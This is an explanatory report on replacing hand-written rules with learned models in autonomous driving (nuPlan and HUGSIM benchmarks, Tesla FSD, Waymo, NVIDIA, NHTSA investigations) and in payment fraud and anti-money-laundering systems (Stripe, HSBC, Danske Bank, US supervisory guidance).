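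The scoring formula can have a similar effect. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) finds that score components based on the human's recorded drive penalise planners that do not imitate it, however well they drive. This bias occurs even with IDM traffic, and changing the score can remove it without changing the simulator.

Hagedorn and colleagues also found that the effect of new traffic depends on the scenarios. On a broader set of mostly easier scenarios, imitation-trained planners lost 5.2 points on average and rule-based planners lost 2.0. On the hard set, imitation-trained planners lost 2.8 and rule-based planners lost 4.5. CaRL, which learned by driving in the simulator with rewards for good driving, came first on both sets with SMART traffic. It led PDM-Closed by one point on the broader set and by eight on the hard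 one. The learned planners' poor driving in 2023 therefore seems to have come more from learning from recordings than from learning in general.

Even CaRL did badly when the researchers added many more cars to lane-change scenarios. In dense traffic, it scored 66 with IDM vehicles and 29 with SMART vehicles. PDM-Closed fell from 62 to 46, while two imitation-trained planners fell from 61 to zero. Rule-based planners tended to fail less severely, for example by staying in their lane. Each traffic density had only ten scenarios, so the individual scores are rough.

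Another benchmark, *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), also varies the style of the surrounding drivers. In one set of scenarios, a learned planner scored 38 with traffic replayed from the recording and 10 with cautious simulated drivers. A closed-loop score therefore means little without a description of the traffic.

### Textbook planners inside a learned system

nuPlan gives every planner the exact positions of other vehicles and a detailed map, which no real car has. Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, tested whether hand-written planners still do well with the imperfect output of a learned perception system. The experiment used UniAD, a 2023 system that turns camera images into a planned path through a chain of learned modules. Look froze UniAD's perception and replaced only its planner, so every planner received the same detected vehicles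 and the same predictions of their movements.

Each of the sixteen replacements combined one of four textbook methods of finding a path with one of four methods of choosing how to move along it. They drove in HUGSIM, a simulator that renders realistic camera images from reconstructions of real drives and adds other cars. UniAD's own planner scored 32.0 out of 100 over 436 scenarios. Nine of the replacements scored higher, with the best reaching 41.8, and seven scored lower. Picking the best of sixteen exaggerates its advantage a little, but the runner-up, which optimised the car's movement in the same way, reached 41.0, and Look did not tune any of the planners on HUGSIM.

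The gain was largest with stationary cars (18.8 points) and oncoming cars (17.8). UniAD's planner hit the stationary car in 31 of 80 scenarios, and the best textbook planner hit it in 13. The gain was largest in scenarios where the two planners drove at similar speeds, so greater caution does not explain the result. There was no gain against cars that steered at the vehicle (−1.0, with a standard error of 2.8). The textbook planner relies on UniAD's predictions of where other cars will go, and those predictions did not include the turn.

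Freezing the perception also helps locate faults. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them, the best textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, so better planning could have avoided those crashes. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and the experiment cannot show whether perception or planning was at fault. A team with a shadow log can do the same by giving the rule and the model identical inputs where both can use them.

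HUGSIM's score does not penalise driving in the oncoming lane, which may favour the textbook planners. nuPlan's score does, and there the planner that was best on HUGSIM scored 81.6, compared with 90.0 for a simpler textbook planner that keeps to the route. According to Look, planners that search for their own path tend to cut corners through the oncoming lane.

UniAD is also an old system by now. A newer learned system, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios, ahead of all sixteen textbook planners. Two others scored 48.7 and 54.7, but on different versions of the test, so their scores are less directly comparable. Look's experiment is good evidence that a learned planner can be worse than a hand-written one with the same input, but it does not show that hand-written planners beat the best learned ones.

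### Weak baselines and scores that favour one side

The choice of rule-based baseline can also decide the outcome. In *RAD-LAD*, Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) improved PDM-Closed by letting it change lanes and search for a new route at every step. This raised its score on Test14-hard from 75.2 to 80.5, compared with 70.8 for the best learned planner they list. They leave out CaRL, which scored 85 with IDM traffic in the tests by Hagedorn and colleagues. On a second set of difficult scenarios, the changes raised PDM-Closed's score from 42 to 72. Many of the hard cases were hard for PDM-Closed only because it could not change lanes.

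Test14-hard makes this problem worse because researchers built it by running PDM-Closed on 100 scenarios of each type and keeping the 20 where it scored lowest. Any planner with different weaknesses will look better on such a set. The same happens if a team tests a new model only on the old rule's known failures, because the set leaves out cases the rule handled well but the model might not.

PDM-Closed has an advantage on nuPlan because it chooses among its candidate paths with a formula that closely resembles the benchmark's score and uses the same weights. Look's simpler textbook planner uses its own formula, yet it scored only 2.8 points lower than PDM-Closed on the broader set and about four points higher on the hard one. That suggests the resemblance is not the main reason for PDM-Closed's success. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the resemblance, however, because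 Look tuned its formula's weights to raise the nuPlan score.

Even nuPlan's closed-loop score depends partly on agreement with the human driver. It measures the planner's progress relative to the human's, and the human drivers often broke the speed limit, so a planner that obeys the limit can hardly get a full score.

These tests are also much too small to estimate how often a planner would crash on the road. The 1,118 scenarios add up to less than five hours of driving. PDM-Hybrid caused a collision in about 2% of them, or roughly one for every 12 minutes of deliberately difficult driving. Some of these collisions are probably artefacts, since vehicles can appear suddenly in the recordings. Even a replay of the human drivers scores 99 out of 100 for avoiding collisions. The recordings exclude heavy rain and night driving, and simulated pedestrians and cyclists do not react to the car.

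Simulation is better suited to finding faults and to checking whether one planner still beats another when conditions change. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* recommends at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test with traffic that reacts. Diffusion and SMART traffic gave opposite results, which is a reason to use at least two traffic models. A team that wants to replace a braking rule should also let the rule control the car in the same simulations, after fixing its known faults that are easy to correct.

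## Reports from driving: comparison fleets, removed code and independent checks

Tesla has used its customers' cars for shadow deployment since at least 2017, and in 2024 it moved those cars' driving decisions from hand-written code to a neural network. Few companies have been better placed to compare the two, but Tesla has published almost nothing about how it did so. Outsiders have to rely on the company's descriptions of its method, federal investigations and crash statistics, none of which directly compares the old code with the network.

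### Tesla's shadow mode

Companies with a permit to test self-driving cars in California report to the state each year. For 2017, Tesla reported no tests in autonomous mode on California's public roads and described its alternative in a letter, which the trade magazine Automotive Testing Technology International quoted in February 2018. New features ran in "shadow mode" in hundreds of thousands of customers' cars during ordinary driving, where they processed live input but could not move the controls. The cars sent data back to Tesla over the air. Tesla wrote that it compared these features with Autopilot, its existing driver assistance system, and with "how drivers actually drive", but neither comparison establishes who was right.

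Tesla gave a fuller example at an investor event in April 2019, where Andrej Karpathy, then its head of AI, described a network that predicts whether a car in the next lane is about to cut in. Tesla trained the network on fleet clips of cars moving into the lane ahead, rather than writing rules based on turn signals and sideways movement. Because each clip showed the lane change, a computer could automatically label the seconds before it. The trained network then ran in shadow, while Tesla collected its false alarms and missed cut-ins and added them to the training data. After several rounds, Tesla let the predictions influence the car.

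Cut-ins suit shadow deployment unusually well. Whether another car cuts in is known within seconds, whatever the network predicted, so selective labels are not a problem. The live system could still behave a little differently, because a car that slows when it expects a cut-in opens a gap that may invite one. Braking is much harder to judge, because once the driver has braked, nobody finds out whether the shadow model's later braking would have been soon enough.

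### Why uploaded disagreements give no error rate

A fleet records far more video than it can upload. Tesla therefore uses triggers, which are conditions that make a car save and upload a clip. In a 2021 talk, Karpathy counted 221 of them, including one for mismatches between radar and camera readings.

Suppose a fleet passes a million cars in neighbouring lanes, and 10,000 of them cut in. The predictor anticipates 9,000 of these cut-ins, misses 1,000 and raises 3,000 false alarms. If the fleet uploads a clip of each wrong prediction, the team receives 4,000 clips. A predictor that missed 1,000 cut-ins out of 100,000 and raised 3,000 false alarms would also produce 4,000 clips, although its miss rate would be 1% instead of 10%. The clips are valuable for training, but the team can't calculate a miss rate without knowing how many cut-ins there were.

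Cars could count the cut-ins and send only the totals, which takes almost no bandwidth. But the count depends on the same cameras and software as the predictor. If the system never detects the car that cuts in, the trigger does not fire and the cut-in is not counted. To find those cases, people have to label a random sample of video, most of it uneventful.

### Removing 300,000 lines of code

Tesla sells a more ambitious system called Full Self-Driving (FSD), though the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) describes a drive with version 12 that Musk livestreamed in August 2023. Musk said that version 11 contained over 300,000 lines of C++, including explicit instructions for roundabouts, and that version 12 had "basically none of that". Instead, a neural network learned to drive from videos of human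 driving. No line of code told it to slow down for speed bumps, leave room for cyclists or stop at stop signs.

The network took over city driving on customers' cars in 2024. It took over highway driving at the end of September that year, according to Hetzner (2025) in *Elon Musk praises the 'exponential improvement' he's seeing*.

During the livestream, the car slowed for a stop sign but rolled over the line without stopping. Ashok Elluswamy, the head of the Autopilot software team, said Tesla's data showed that only 0.5% of human drivers come to a complete stop. Musk added that regulators insisted on full stops, so Tesla had trained the system specially to make them. By Elluswamy's figure, a planner that always stops fully, as the law requires, would behave differently from human drivers at 199 of every 200 stop signs. Tesla had deleted the code for this rule and now had to teach the rule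 through examples. The rolling stop suggests that the training had not fully worked. Later in the drive, Musk intervened when the car almost went through a red light.

### What Tesla has published about the comparison

Tesla may well have compared the two versions in shadow and in simulation before release, but it has not published an agreement rate, an analysis of the disagreements or the conditions that version 12 had to meet. Hetzner reports that, as of January 2025, Tesla had never released its development team's internal results.

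The nearest public substitute is a website where volunteers log their drives. On highways, they recorded 724 miles per critical intervention with version 13.2, up from 85 with version 12.5, and Musk called this exponential improvement. These figures don't isolate the effect of the highway switch, because version 12.5 includes builds from before and after it. Hetzner notes that the improvement is much more linear if one counts only the builds after the switch. Version 13.2 also ran only on cars with Tesla's newer computer, and volunteers decide for themselves when to use the system. In cities, the figure rose from 21 miles to 40, but the network was already driving there in both versions, so that increase doesn't measure the effect of removing rules.

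In July 2026, the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). One concerns "regressions", a metric Tesla often uses in internal documents. In software engineering, a regression is something that worked before a change and fails after it, much like a negative flip. NHTSA asked Tesla to define the term, supply any comparisons of performance across versions and explain how it calculates the metrics. The letter is about driving in poor visibility and Tesla's 2021 decision to stop using radar, so the answers may not cover the change to version 12.

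The Dutch vehicle authority approved FSD in April 2026 and sealed its safety review at Tesla's request, according to *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026). The authority may have seen a good comparison, but outsiders cannot check it.

### The federal investigations

NHTSA has opened several files on Tesla's driving software. The table gives the counts from when each file was opened, except for the visibility investigation, whose counts date from its upgrade.

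| Subject | Opened | Vehicles | Reports | Injuries and deaths | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking traffic laws with FSD engaged | 7 October 2025 | 2.88 million | 58, including 14 crashes | 23 injuries, no deaths | Questions to Tesla, 3 December 2025 |
| Crashes in poor visibility with FSD engaged | 17 October 2024, upgraded 18 March 2026 | 3.20 million | 9, all crashes | 1 injury, 1 death | Questions to Tesla, 2 July 2026 |
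| Robotaxis speeding in school zones | 9 October 2026 | About 1,000 | 4, no crashes | None | Review of a petition |

Neither of the first two investigations appears to have ended by early December 2026. In March, the news site Electrek described both as still running, alongside a separate inquiry into how Tesla reports crashes.

NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) mostly concerns cars that entered intersections on a red light or moved into lanes for oncoming traffic. Six of the crashes followed a red light, and some of those cars seem to have stopped before driving on. Several incidents happened at a single intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. Repeated failures at one place are easier to fix than scattered ones, but they also mean the 58 reports may reflect far fewer than 58 separate faults. By December 2025,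 the complaints alone had risen from 44 to 62.

When Tesla dropped radar in 2021 and began to rely on cameras alone, it added software to detect when glare, dust or fog has obscured the cameras' view and to warn the driver. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), this software gave no warning in the crashes the agency reviewed, or gave one only immediately before impact. Tesla's analysis found that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes. There may have been more than nine, since Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently.

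In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA also asked what Tesla had changed to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether each change had made the system miss more real hazards. Tesla once used disagreements between radar and cameras as one of its triggers, but it can no longer learn about such misses this way from a fleet without radar.

The third file is at a much earlier stage. A petitioner requested an investigation and sent three video links. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records only that the agency will decide whether to grant the request.

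### Why the files do not settle the question of rules

These files do not show that removing hand-written rules caused the failures. The only death in the visibility file happened on 28 November 2023, before the network took over driving on customers' cars, so hand-written code was presumably still choosing the car's path. Both investigations cover all versions of FSD, and neither has published a failure rate for each version, so nobody can tell whether failures became more or less common after the change.

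A hand-written rule to stop at red lights can prevent a car from running one only if the car recognises the light as red. If the cameras' software classified the light as green, the car would run it under the rule just as it would under the network. In the December 2025 letter, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asks Tesla for the evidence that would distinguish the two cases. For each crash, Tesla must state how the system classified the traffic signal, whether that classification was correct and what the car planned to do. Crashes in which the car identified the red light and drove on regardless would be strong evidence for keeping a separate rule.

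The same letter requests the software version in each incident and the miles driven each month, but not the miles driven on each version. An analyst could still use release dates to estimate incident rates before and after the switch, but only roughly, because the estimate would depend largely on complaints, which tend to rise when a problem is in the news.

Individual crash reports are even harder to interpret. Popa describes two Teslas that stopped in live freeway lanes in October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Other vehicles hit them, and both drivers died. A driver assistance system was verifiably engaged in each, but Tesla redacted the software version and the description of the crash as confidential business information. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) reports further deaths and similar redactions.

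A driver-assistance system can be engaged during a crash without causing it. In Texas, a Tesla hit a home and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that federal investigators found the driver had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Without such details, an outsider cannot tell whether the software or the driver was at fault, let alone whether a software fault was in the network or the old code.

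### The dispute over Tesla's safety figures

Tesla's executives have claimed that a car using FSD is as much as ten times safer than one with a human driver. On 16 June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine these claims. Their letter, which comes from Senator Markey's office (2026) and draws on a Reuters investigation, lists several faults in the comparison:

- Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but counted other cars' crashes if a vehicle needed towing, which includes many milder ones. If tow-away crashes are twice as common as airbag crashes, a system exactly as safe as a human driver will look twice as safe.
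- It compared its cars with the average vehicle on US roads, which is much older and has fewer safety features.
- It counted a crash as involving FSD only if the system was active within the last five seconds. Federal reporting rules use 30 seconds. If a driver takes over from a dangerous manoeuvre and crashes six seconds later, Tesla's figures treat the crash as a human one.
- A severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it.

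All four faults would make FSD look safer than it is, and the objections are sound. But the senators do not estimate the size of the combined effect, so their letter does not show that FSD is more dangerous than ordinary driving. They also criticise NHTSA, which does not require companies to report how many miles their cars travel.

Even with every fault corrected, Tesla's figures would still describe the software together with a driver who is supposed to prevent its mistakes, so they cannot show how either the network or the old code would perform alone. The two versions could have similar crash rates if drivers intervened more often with one of them.

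### The case for removing rules

Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, from August 2026, lists Tesla, Wayve and Waabi among the companies that favour end-to-end driving, in which one neural network turns raw sensor data into driving commands.

One argument for this design is that good driving involves judgements that nobody knows how to write down. In October 2025, Elluswamy gave the example of a large puddle on a narrow road. A driver can go through it or briefly use the oncoming lane, and the better choice depends on how far ahead the road is clear, how deep the water looks and who else is around. An engineer would have to assign a weight to each of these factors in advance, whereas a network can learn the trade-off from the many drivers who have faced it.

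A second argument is that separating perception from planning can lose information. A conventional system passes its planner a list of objects with positions and speeds. Elluswamy gave the example of birds, some about to cross the road and others intending to stay where they are. A person can see the difference, but a list that contains only "bird, stationary" omits it. With a single network, training can adjust perception according to how well the system drives, so the network can keep the information that matters for driving.

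Maintenance is a third reason, and has the widest support. Hundreds of thousands of lines of interacting instructions are difficult to change safely, as payment companies found with a few hundred rules. Even Waymo, the robotaxi company that argues most openly against pure end-to-end driving, agrees. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, published in August 2026, describes the industry's early collections of specialised modules as unmaintainable at scale. Waymo now prefers a few large models that learn from data what is relevant, instead of relying on "brittle human priors".

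The main weakness of these arguments is that they concern average performance and development costs. A network that handles puddles better than any rule may still occasionally run a red light.

### Waymo's validation layer and NVIDIA's second stack

Waymo and the end-to-end developers therefore disagree less about whether driving should be learned than about whether a separate system should be able to overrule the learned driver. Waymo adds an onboard validation layer that checks every path the driver proposes and blocks any that would break a physical limit or a traffic law, or risk a collision. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads the company's onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet Waymo's safety standard at the scale it operates. Axios gives no test results for this claim, and notes that the standards Waymo recommends would favour Waymo because of its long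 head start.

Waymo describes the validation layer as an AI-based system that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) and techniques inspired by generative AI. People set the limits, but learned components help judge whether a path would exceed them. This makes the layer more capable than a simple rule but harder to verify. The simple controller in a Simplex design can be backed by a proof, which is difficult to obtain for a learned component.

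The layer adds less protection if it makes the same mistakes as the driver. Waymo's earlier *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, from December 2025, calls the layer separate, but also explains that the model that generates the car's path produces signals for validating that path. If that model fails to detect a pedestrian and the layer relies on the model's list of objects, the model can generate a path that hits the pedestrian and the layer will approve it. Lidar and radar reduce the risk because they can detect things that cameras miss, but any inputs the layer shares with the model still limit its independence.

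Waymo's Critic, a model that searches recorded and simulated drives for bad driving, may also share errors with the driver it checks. Waymo presents the Critic as a safeguard against the driver "grading its own homework", but the driver, the simulator and the Critic all derive from one foundation model. Experiments with language models have found that related models tend to share errors.

NVIDIA, which supplies chips and driving software to carmakers, keeps a complete older system instead. At the CES trade show in January 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, described a car with two full sets of driving software, called stacks. One is a learned model that reasons about what it sees, and the other is a classical stack with a traceable design, which took NVIDIA years to build. A safety evaluator checks whether the learned model can handle the situation with confidence and, if not, hands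 control to the classical stack.

This design keeps the rule baseline in service after the learned model is deployed, and every drive could also serve as a comparison between the two. Its weak point is the evaluator. A learned model is often confident when it is wrong, and in those cases the evaluator would never hand control to the classical stack. The handover also has to come early enough, as in a Simplex design. A company that keeps both stacks has to maintain the old code that end-to-end developers wanted to remove.

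Any separate check can also raise false alarms. A layer that forbids crossing a solid line may leave a car stuck behind a broken-down lorry. Stopping is not always safe either, as the two freeway deaths show, regardless of why those cars stopped.

### What crash rates add

Waymo's cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, so their crash record shows how the system performs without a supervising driver. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, compared that record with human driving in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police, according to *Waymo's Driverless Cars Crash Less than Humans* (Walford, 2026).

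The researchers made many judgement calls to reach that figure. They began with the crash reports that several companies filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. They deleted hundreds of duplicates and then about a quarter of the remaining reports, for example because the automation was off or no real crash had occurred. Companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, whereas people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore decided case by case whether an ordinary driver would have called the police. They counted a crash in which an airbag deployed, but not one in which a person complained of pain and then left the scene.

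These decisions could be wrong in either direction, but they are unlikely to account for the whole difference. The study counted 32 Waymo crashes for every 100 human crashes, so the researchers would have had to wrongly exclude 68 of every 100 relevant Waymo crashes to hide equal crash rates. In December 2025, Waymo reported an even larger difference for serious-injury crashes, with less than a tenth as many as human drivers after well over 100 million miles. There is less room to dispute which serious crashes count, but that figure comes from the company.

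Deaths are too rare to support the same confidence. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers. Waymo had driven more than 200 million miles by August 2026, which is still short of that distance. The insurance study can't be extended to other companies, because only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage.

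For a team replacing a rule baseline, the larger limitation is that all these studies compare the fleets with human drivers. Waymo's software changed throughout the period, from many specialised modules towards a few large models, but the study reports a single figure for the whole period. The fleet could be much safer than human drivers even if one of those changes had made it slightly less safe. The study also cannot show how many crashes the validation layer prevented. Waymo could estimate that from its own logs by simulating what would have happened each time the layer blocked a path.

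## Reports from payments and anti-money-laundering systems

Payment companies, unlike carmakers, can let through a few payments that their system would have blocked and see what happens. Stripe has explained in detail how it did this. Banks that monitor accounts for money laundering have less evidence, because laundering seldom has a victim who complains. Their published figures depend mostly on their own investigators' judgement.

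### Blocks and alerts

Hand-written payment rules come in a few common forms. A threshold rule stops payments above a certain amount. A velocity limit counts events over time, such as declined attempts on one card in a day, and acts when the count gets too high. A block list refuses payments from particular cards or internet addresses.

A learned model uses much of the same information but combines it into one score. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Michael Manapat's 2018 talk about Stripe's fraud system, lists inputs such as whether the card's country matches that of the buyer's internet address, whether the address belongs to an anonymising service, and how often the card was declined in the past day. Stripe's model used thousands of such inputs to predict whether the cardholder would dispute the payment as fraud, and the system blocked payments that scored above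 a cut-off. The cut-off is as deterministic as any hand-written rule, so the outcomes of blocked payments are also unknown when one scoring model replaces another.

Money-laundering monitoring systems usually raise alerts rather than block transactions. An investigator then examines the customer's activity, and if it looks suspicious, the bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the authorities. HSBC screens over 1.2 billion transactions a month this way, according to May (2023), in *Fighting money launderers with artificial intelligence at HSBC*, an article by one of the bank's financial crime executives. Under the bank's old rules, staff specified what the system should look for, and investigators spent much of their time on innocent transactions.

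Unlike a block, an alert doesn't stop the transaction, but the bank still rarely learns whether it was money laundering. Investigators judge only the cases that reach them, and a suspicious activity report (SAR) records a suspicion that may be wrong. No one complains about laundering that goes unnoticed, whereas a cardholder will probably report a purchase made with a stolen card.

### Champions and challengers

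Banks and payment companies often call the system in charge the champion and its possible replacement the challenger. The challenger can run in shadow or decide a share of live cases, as in a canary release. Denmark's Danske Bank used this arrangement for fraud detection. *Danske Bank Innovating in Artificial Intelligence*, an account by the bank's technology supplier, Teradata, describes live comparisons in which a successful challenger became the champion.

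A cardholder may take two months to notice a fraudulent payment, so Manapat leaves 60 days for disputes to come in. In the talk's example, a team that launches a model on 31 December trains it on payments from January to September and tests it on those from October. If a shadow run ends on 31 October, the team also has to wait until the end of December to score its last payments, and the pattern of fraud may have changed by then.

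Fraudsters also respond to the decisions they see. Some test stolen cards with thousands of small charges and learn from which ones succeed. While a challenger runs in shadow, they see only the champion's decisions, so they keep adapting to the champion. The challenger may catch many of the frauds that the champion misses, but once it replaces the champion, the same people will start looking for its weaknesses. A longer shadow run cannot show how quickly they will find those weaknesses.

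Stripe's older models caught 59% of card-testing attacks on its largest users, and a new model trained on tens of billions of payments caught 97%, according to WhiteSight's *Stripe's fraud detection and prevention system is secretly its best salesman*, which quotes Stripe's head of applied machine learning. False declines did not rise. Card testing has fallen by 80% on Stripe while growing across the industry, so some attackers may have moved to easier targets.

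Stripe needed a list of attacks to calculate a detection rate of 97%. American Banker's *How Stripe 'teaches' tech to beat the payments fraud exam* describes how the company labels card testing for training. Stripe checks individual transactions, searches for fraud patterns, uses reports of new attack types and reviews cases manually. If Stripe measured detection with similar labels, the 97% leaves out any attack that all these methods missed.

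Teams can also mistake other problems for adaptation by fraudsters. In Manapat's example, a team retrains its model a year later with the same method and the same amount of data, and the new model does much worse. Manapat attributes most of the decline to the first model, though people often suspect that fraudsters have changed their behaviour. The first model had blocked the fraud it recognised for a year, so the new model had no outcomes to learn from for those payments. Training data collected while a strict set of rules was in force has the same gap.

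### Stripe's random release

Stripe's solution was to release a random share of the payments that its model would have blocked. In the simplest version Manapat describes, each payment above the cut-off has a 5% chance of going through. Manapat illustrates this with a million invented payments. Of these, 900,000 score below the cut-off, including 10,000 that turn out to be fraudulent. The other 100,000 score above it. Stripe releases 5,000 of those, and 4,000 prove fraudulent, which implies about 80,000 frauds among the 100,000. The model therefore identifies about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, a recall of 89%.

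This estimate includes frauds that the model missed, because those payments went through and the cardholders disputed them. The same method can cover payments that neither a rule nor its replacement would stop, which an analysis of only the payments on which the two disagree leaves out. The method still misses fraud that cardholders never notice.

A uniform 5% spends much of the money on payments that are almost certainly fraudulent. Stripe therefore made release more likely just above the cut-off, where the model was least certain, and very rare for the highest scores, where perhaps one payment in 1,000 or 10,000 went through. For each payment, the system logged:

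- an identifier and the fraud score
- the probability of letting the payment through
- what the model alone would have done
- what the system did after the random draw

Analysts then applied inverse-probability weighting to the payments that went through. They could use one log to test any number of new models or cut-offs, whereas a live trial of one challenger measures only that challenger. The released payments also provided training examples of the fraud that Stripe normally blocked.

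The method had some practical problems. Retries can defeat the random draw, as they can in a canary release, so Manapat recommends making one random decision for a whole checkout session. Very small release probabilities also sometimes caused sharp jumps in the precision and recall that Stripe calculated over the past 90 days. A payment with a release probability of one in 10,000 counts as 10,000 payments, so the figures can jump when it enters or leaves the 90-day window.

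The talk does not include the experiment's cost to Stripe. Its figure of $10,000 a month is only an example of a budget that a risk team might set. If the average fraud costs $100, that budget covers 100 frauds a month. The team could then release 125 payments a month if four in five were fraudulent, as in the invented example, or 200 near the cut-off, where perhaps half are. The legitimate payments also bring in sales that the merchant would otherwise have lost. But the merchant normally bears the loss from a disputed payment, so a payment company that deliberately releases fraud has to decide whether to compensate its merchants.

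### HSBC and Danske Bank

HSBC replaced its rules for detecting money laundering with a learned system developed with Google. Katkov (2023), in *HSBC*, a profile from the research firm Celent, says the models produced their first results in late 2020 and HSBC tested them on UK data in early 2021. The system went live for the bank's personal customers in the UK later that year, for commercial customers there in early 2022, and in Mexico and Singapore in late 2022. Before launching the model in a new country, HSBC must show in tests that it outperforms the existing system. This requirement is more useful than requiring the model to agree with the rules, because a model that merely copied them would fail it. But Katkov does not explain how HSBC measures performance or how large the improvement must be.

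Danske Bank began its project in 2016 with the more modest aim of complementing its fraud rules and cutting false alarms by at least 20% to 40%, according to Constellation Research's *Nadeem Gulzar*. The table compares the results that the two banks and their suppliers published.

| | HSBC, money laundering | Danske Bank, fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 60% fewer | Not given |
| Confirmed cases | Two to four times as many | 50% or 60% more, depending on the account |
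| False alarms | 60% fewer | 50% or 60% fewer, depending on the account |
| Who reported the figures | HSBC | Danske Bank and Teradata |
| Basis | The year after launch against the year before | One set of figures comes from before production |
| Includes cases neither system flagged | No | Not stated |

HSBC's figures come from two different periods, so the rules and the model did not monitor the same transactions. According to a footnote in May's article, the bank adjusted for seasonal patterns and left out the first month after launch, when a backlog of detections might have inflated the result. These corrections are sensible but can't remove the effects of other changes between the two years. The UK switch also came during the pandemic, when spending habits were unusual.

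Investigators also had more time for each alert because there were fewer of them, and the new system gave them more detail about why it had flagged a customer. Both changes could lead to more SARs even if the model chose customers no better than the rules did. *How Google AI tech helped HSBC revolutionize its AML system* (O'Donogue, 2025) quotes Nish Ranatunga, HSBC's head of financial crime risk models, as saying that the bank now finds more than twice as many SARs as it did under the rules, and four times faster. Ranatunga added that machine learning was not the only reason.

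The improvement is still large. If alerts fell by 60% and confirmed cases doubled, the share of alerts that led to a confirmed case rose fivefold. Better investigation could explain part of that, but probably not all of it. The model also detected kinds of activity that nobody had designed it to find, such as the misuse of business loans.

May applies the 60% reduction to all alerts, while HSBC's *Harnessing the power of AI to fight financial crime* and Google Cloud's *Anti Money Laundering AI* apply it to false positives. Both can be roughly true only if very few of the old alerts were genuine. Suppose the rules raised 1,000 alerts, 20 of them genuine, and the model raised 400, 40 of them genuine. False alarms would fall from 980 to 360, or by 63%. But if 200 of the 1,000 had been genuine and the model again found twice as many, all 400 of its alerts would be genuine and false alarms would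 fall to zero.

These figures don't show whether the model still finds what the rules found. If the rules led to 100 SARs and the model to 200, those 200 could include all of the original 100 or none of them. To find out, HSBC would have to run both systems on the same customers and compare the two lists, and it may well have done so in its tests before launch.

The figures also don't cover customers whom neither system flagged. HSBC's monthly analysis in the UK covers 63 million accounts. If a random sample of 3,000 unflagged accounts contained nothing suspicious, then by the rule of three about 63,000 accounts could still be suspicious. Sampling accounts just below the alert threshold would probably find more laundering per hour of work, but it would miss schemes that the model scores as low risk.

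Danske Bank's results are harder to interpret because its supplier, Teradata, published two versions. Teradata (2017) reports 50% fewer false alarms and about 60% more fraud detected, and a footnote describes both as "Pre-production measures". Teradata's *Danske Bank Fights Fraud with Deep Learning and AI* reports 60% fewer false alarms and 50% more fraud detected. The two accounts may describe different stages of the project, or somebody may have swapped the numbers.

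Danske Bank's old rules caught about 40% of fraud and raised up to 1,200 false alarms a day. Detecting 50% to 60% more fraud would raise that share to between 60% and 64%, so more than a third would still get through. The bank could estimate these shares because customers report missing money, which reveals many of the frauds the system missed. HSBC has no similar way to count the laundering it misses, so it can report that it finds more than before, but not what share of the total it finds.

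### What US supervisors expect

A bank that tests a new model beside its rules may worry that a supervisor will use the results against it. In December 2018, five US agencies tried to reduce that worry with a joint statement on innovation in anti-money-laundering work. According to FinTech Law Report (2019), the agencies said that a pilot programme should not in itself lead to criticism, even if it fails, and that a pilot that exposes gaps in a bank's existing programme will not necessarily lead to supervisory action. They also said they will not automatically assume that a bank's existing process is deficient if a new AI monitoring system finds suspicious activity that the process would have missed.

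In guidance issued in April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, advised banks to validate their models and compare predictions with actual outcomes. When a bank changed an existing model, they recommended testing the old and new versions against the same outcomes, a form of champion and challenger testing. If the new version did no better, they said, it probably needed more work before it could replace the old one. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted the guidance in 2017, and a 2021 statement explained how it applied to anti-money-laundering systems.

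In April 2026, the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdraws the 2021 statement, but its list of withdrawn documents does not include the 2018 statement. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) makes the same change for the banks that the Federal Reserve supervises. The new guidance still covers outcomes analysis, but it applies mainly to banks with over $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards. Banks will not face supervisory criticism for not following it.

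The new guidance excludes deterministic rule-based processes unless they rest on statistical, economic or financial theory. In a shadow comparison, it may therefore apply to the learned model but not to the rules, although rules with thresholds that came from a statistical analysis may still count as models. A bank could conclude that keeping a poor set of rules involves less paperwork than replacing it, but the incentive to keep them is weak when the guidance isn't enforceable.

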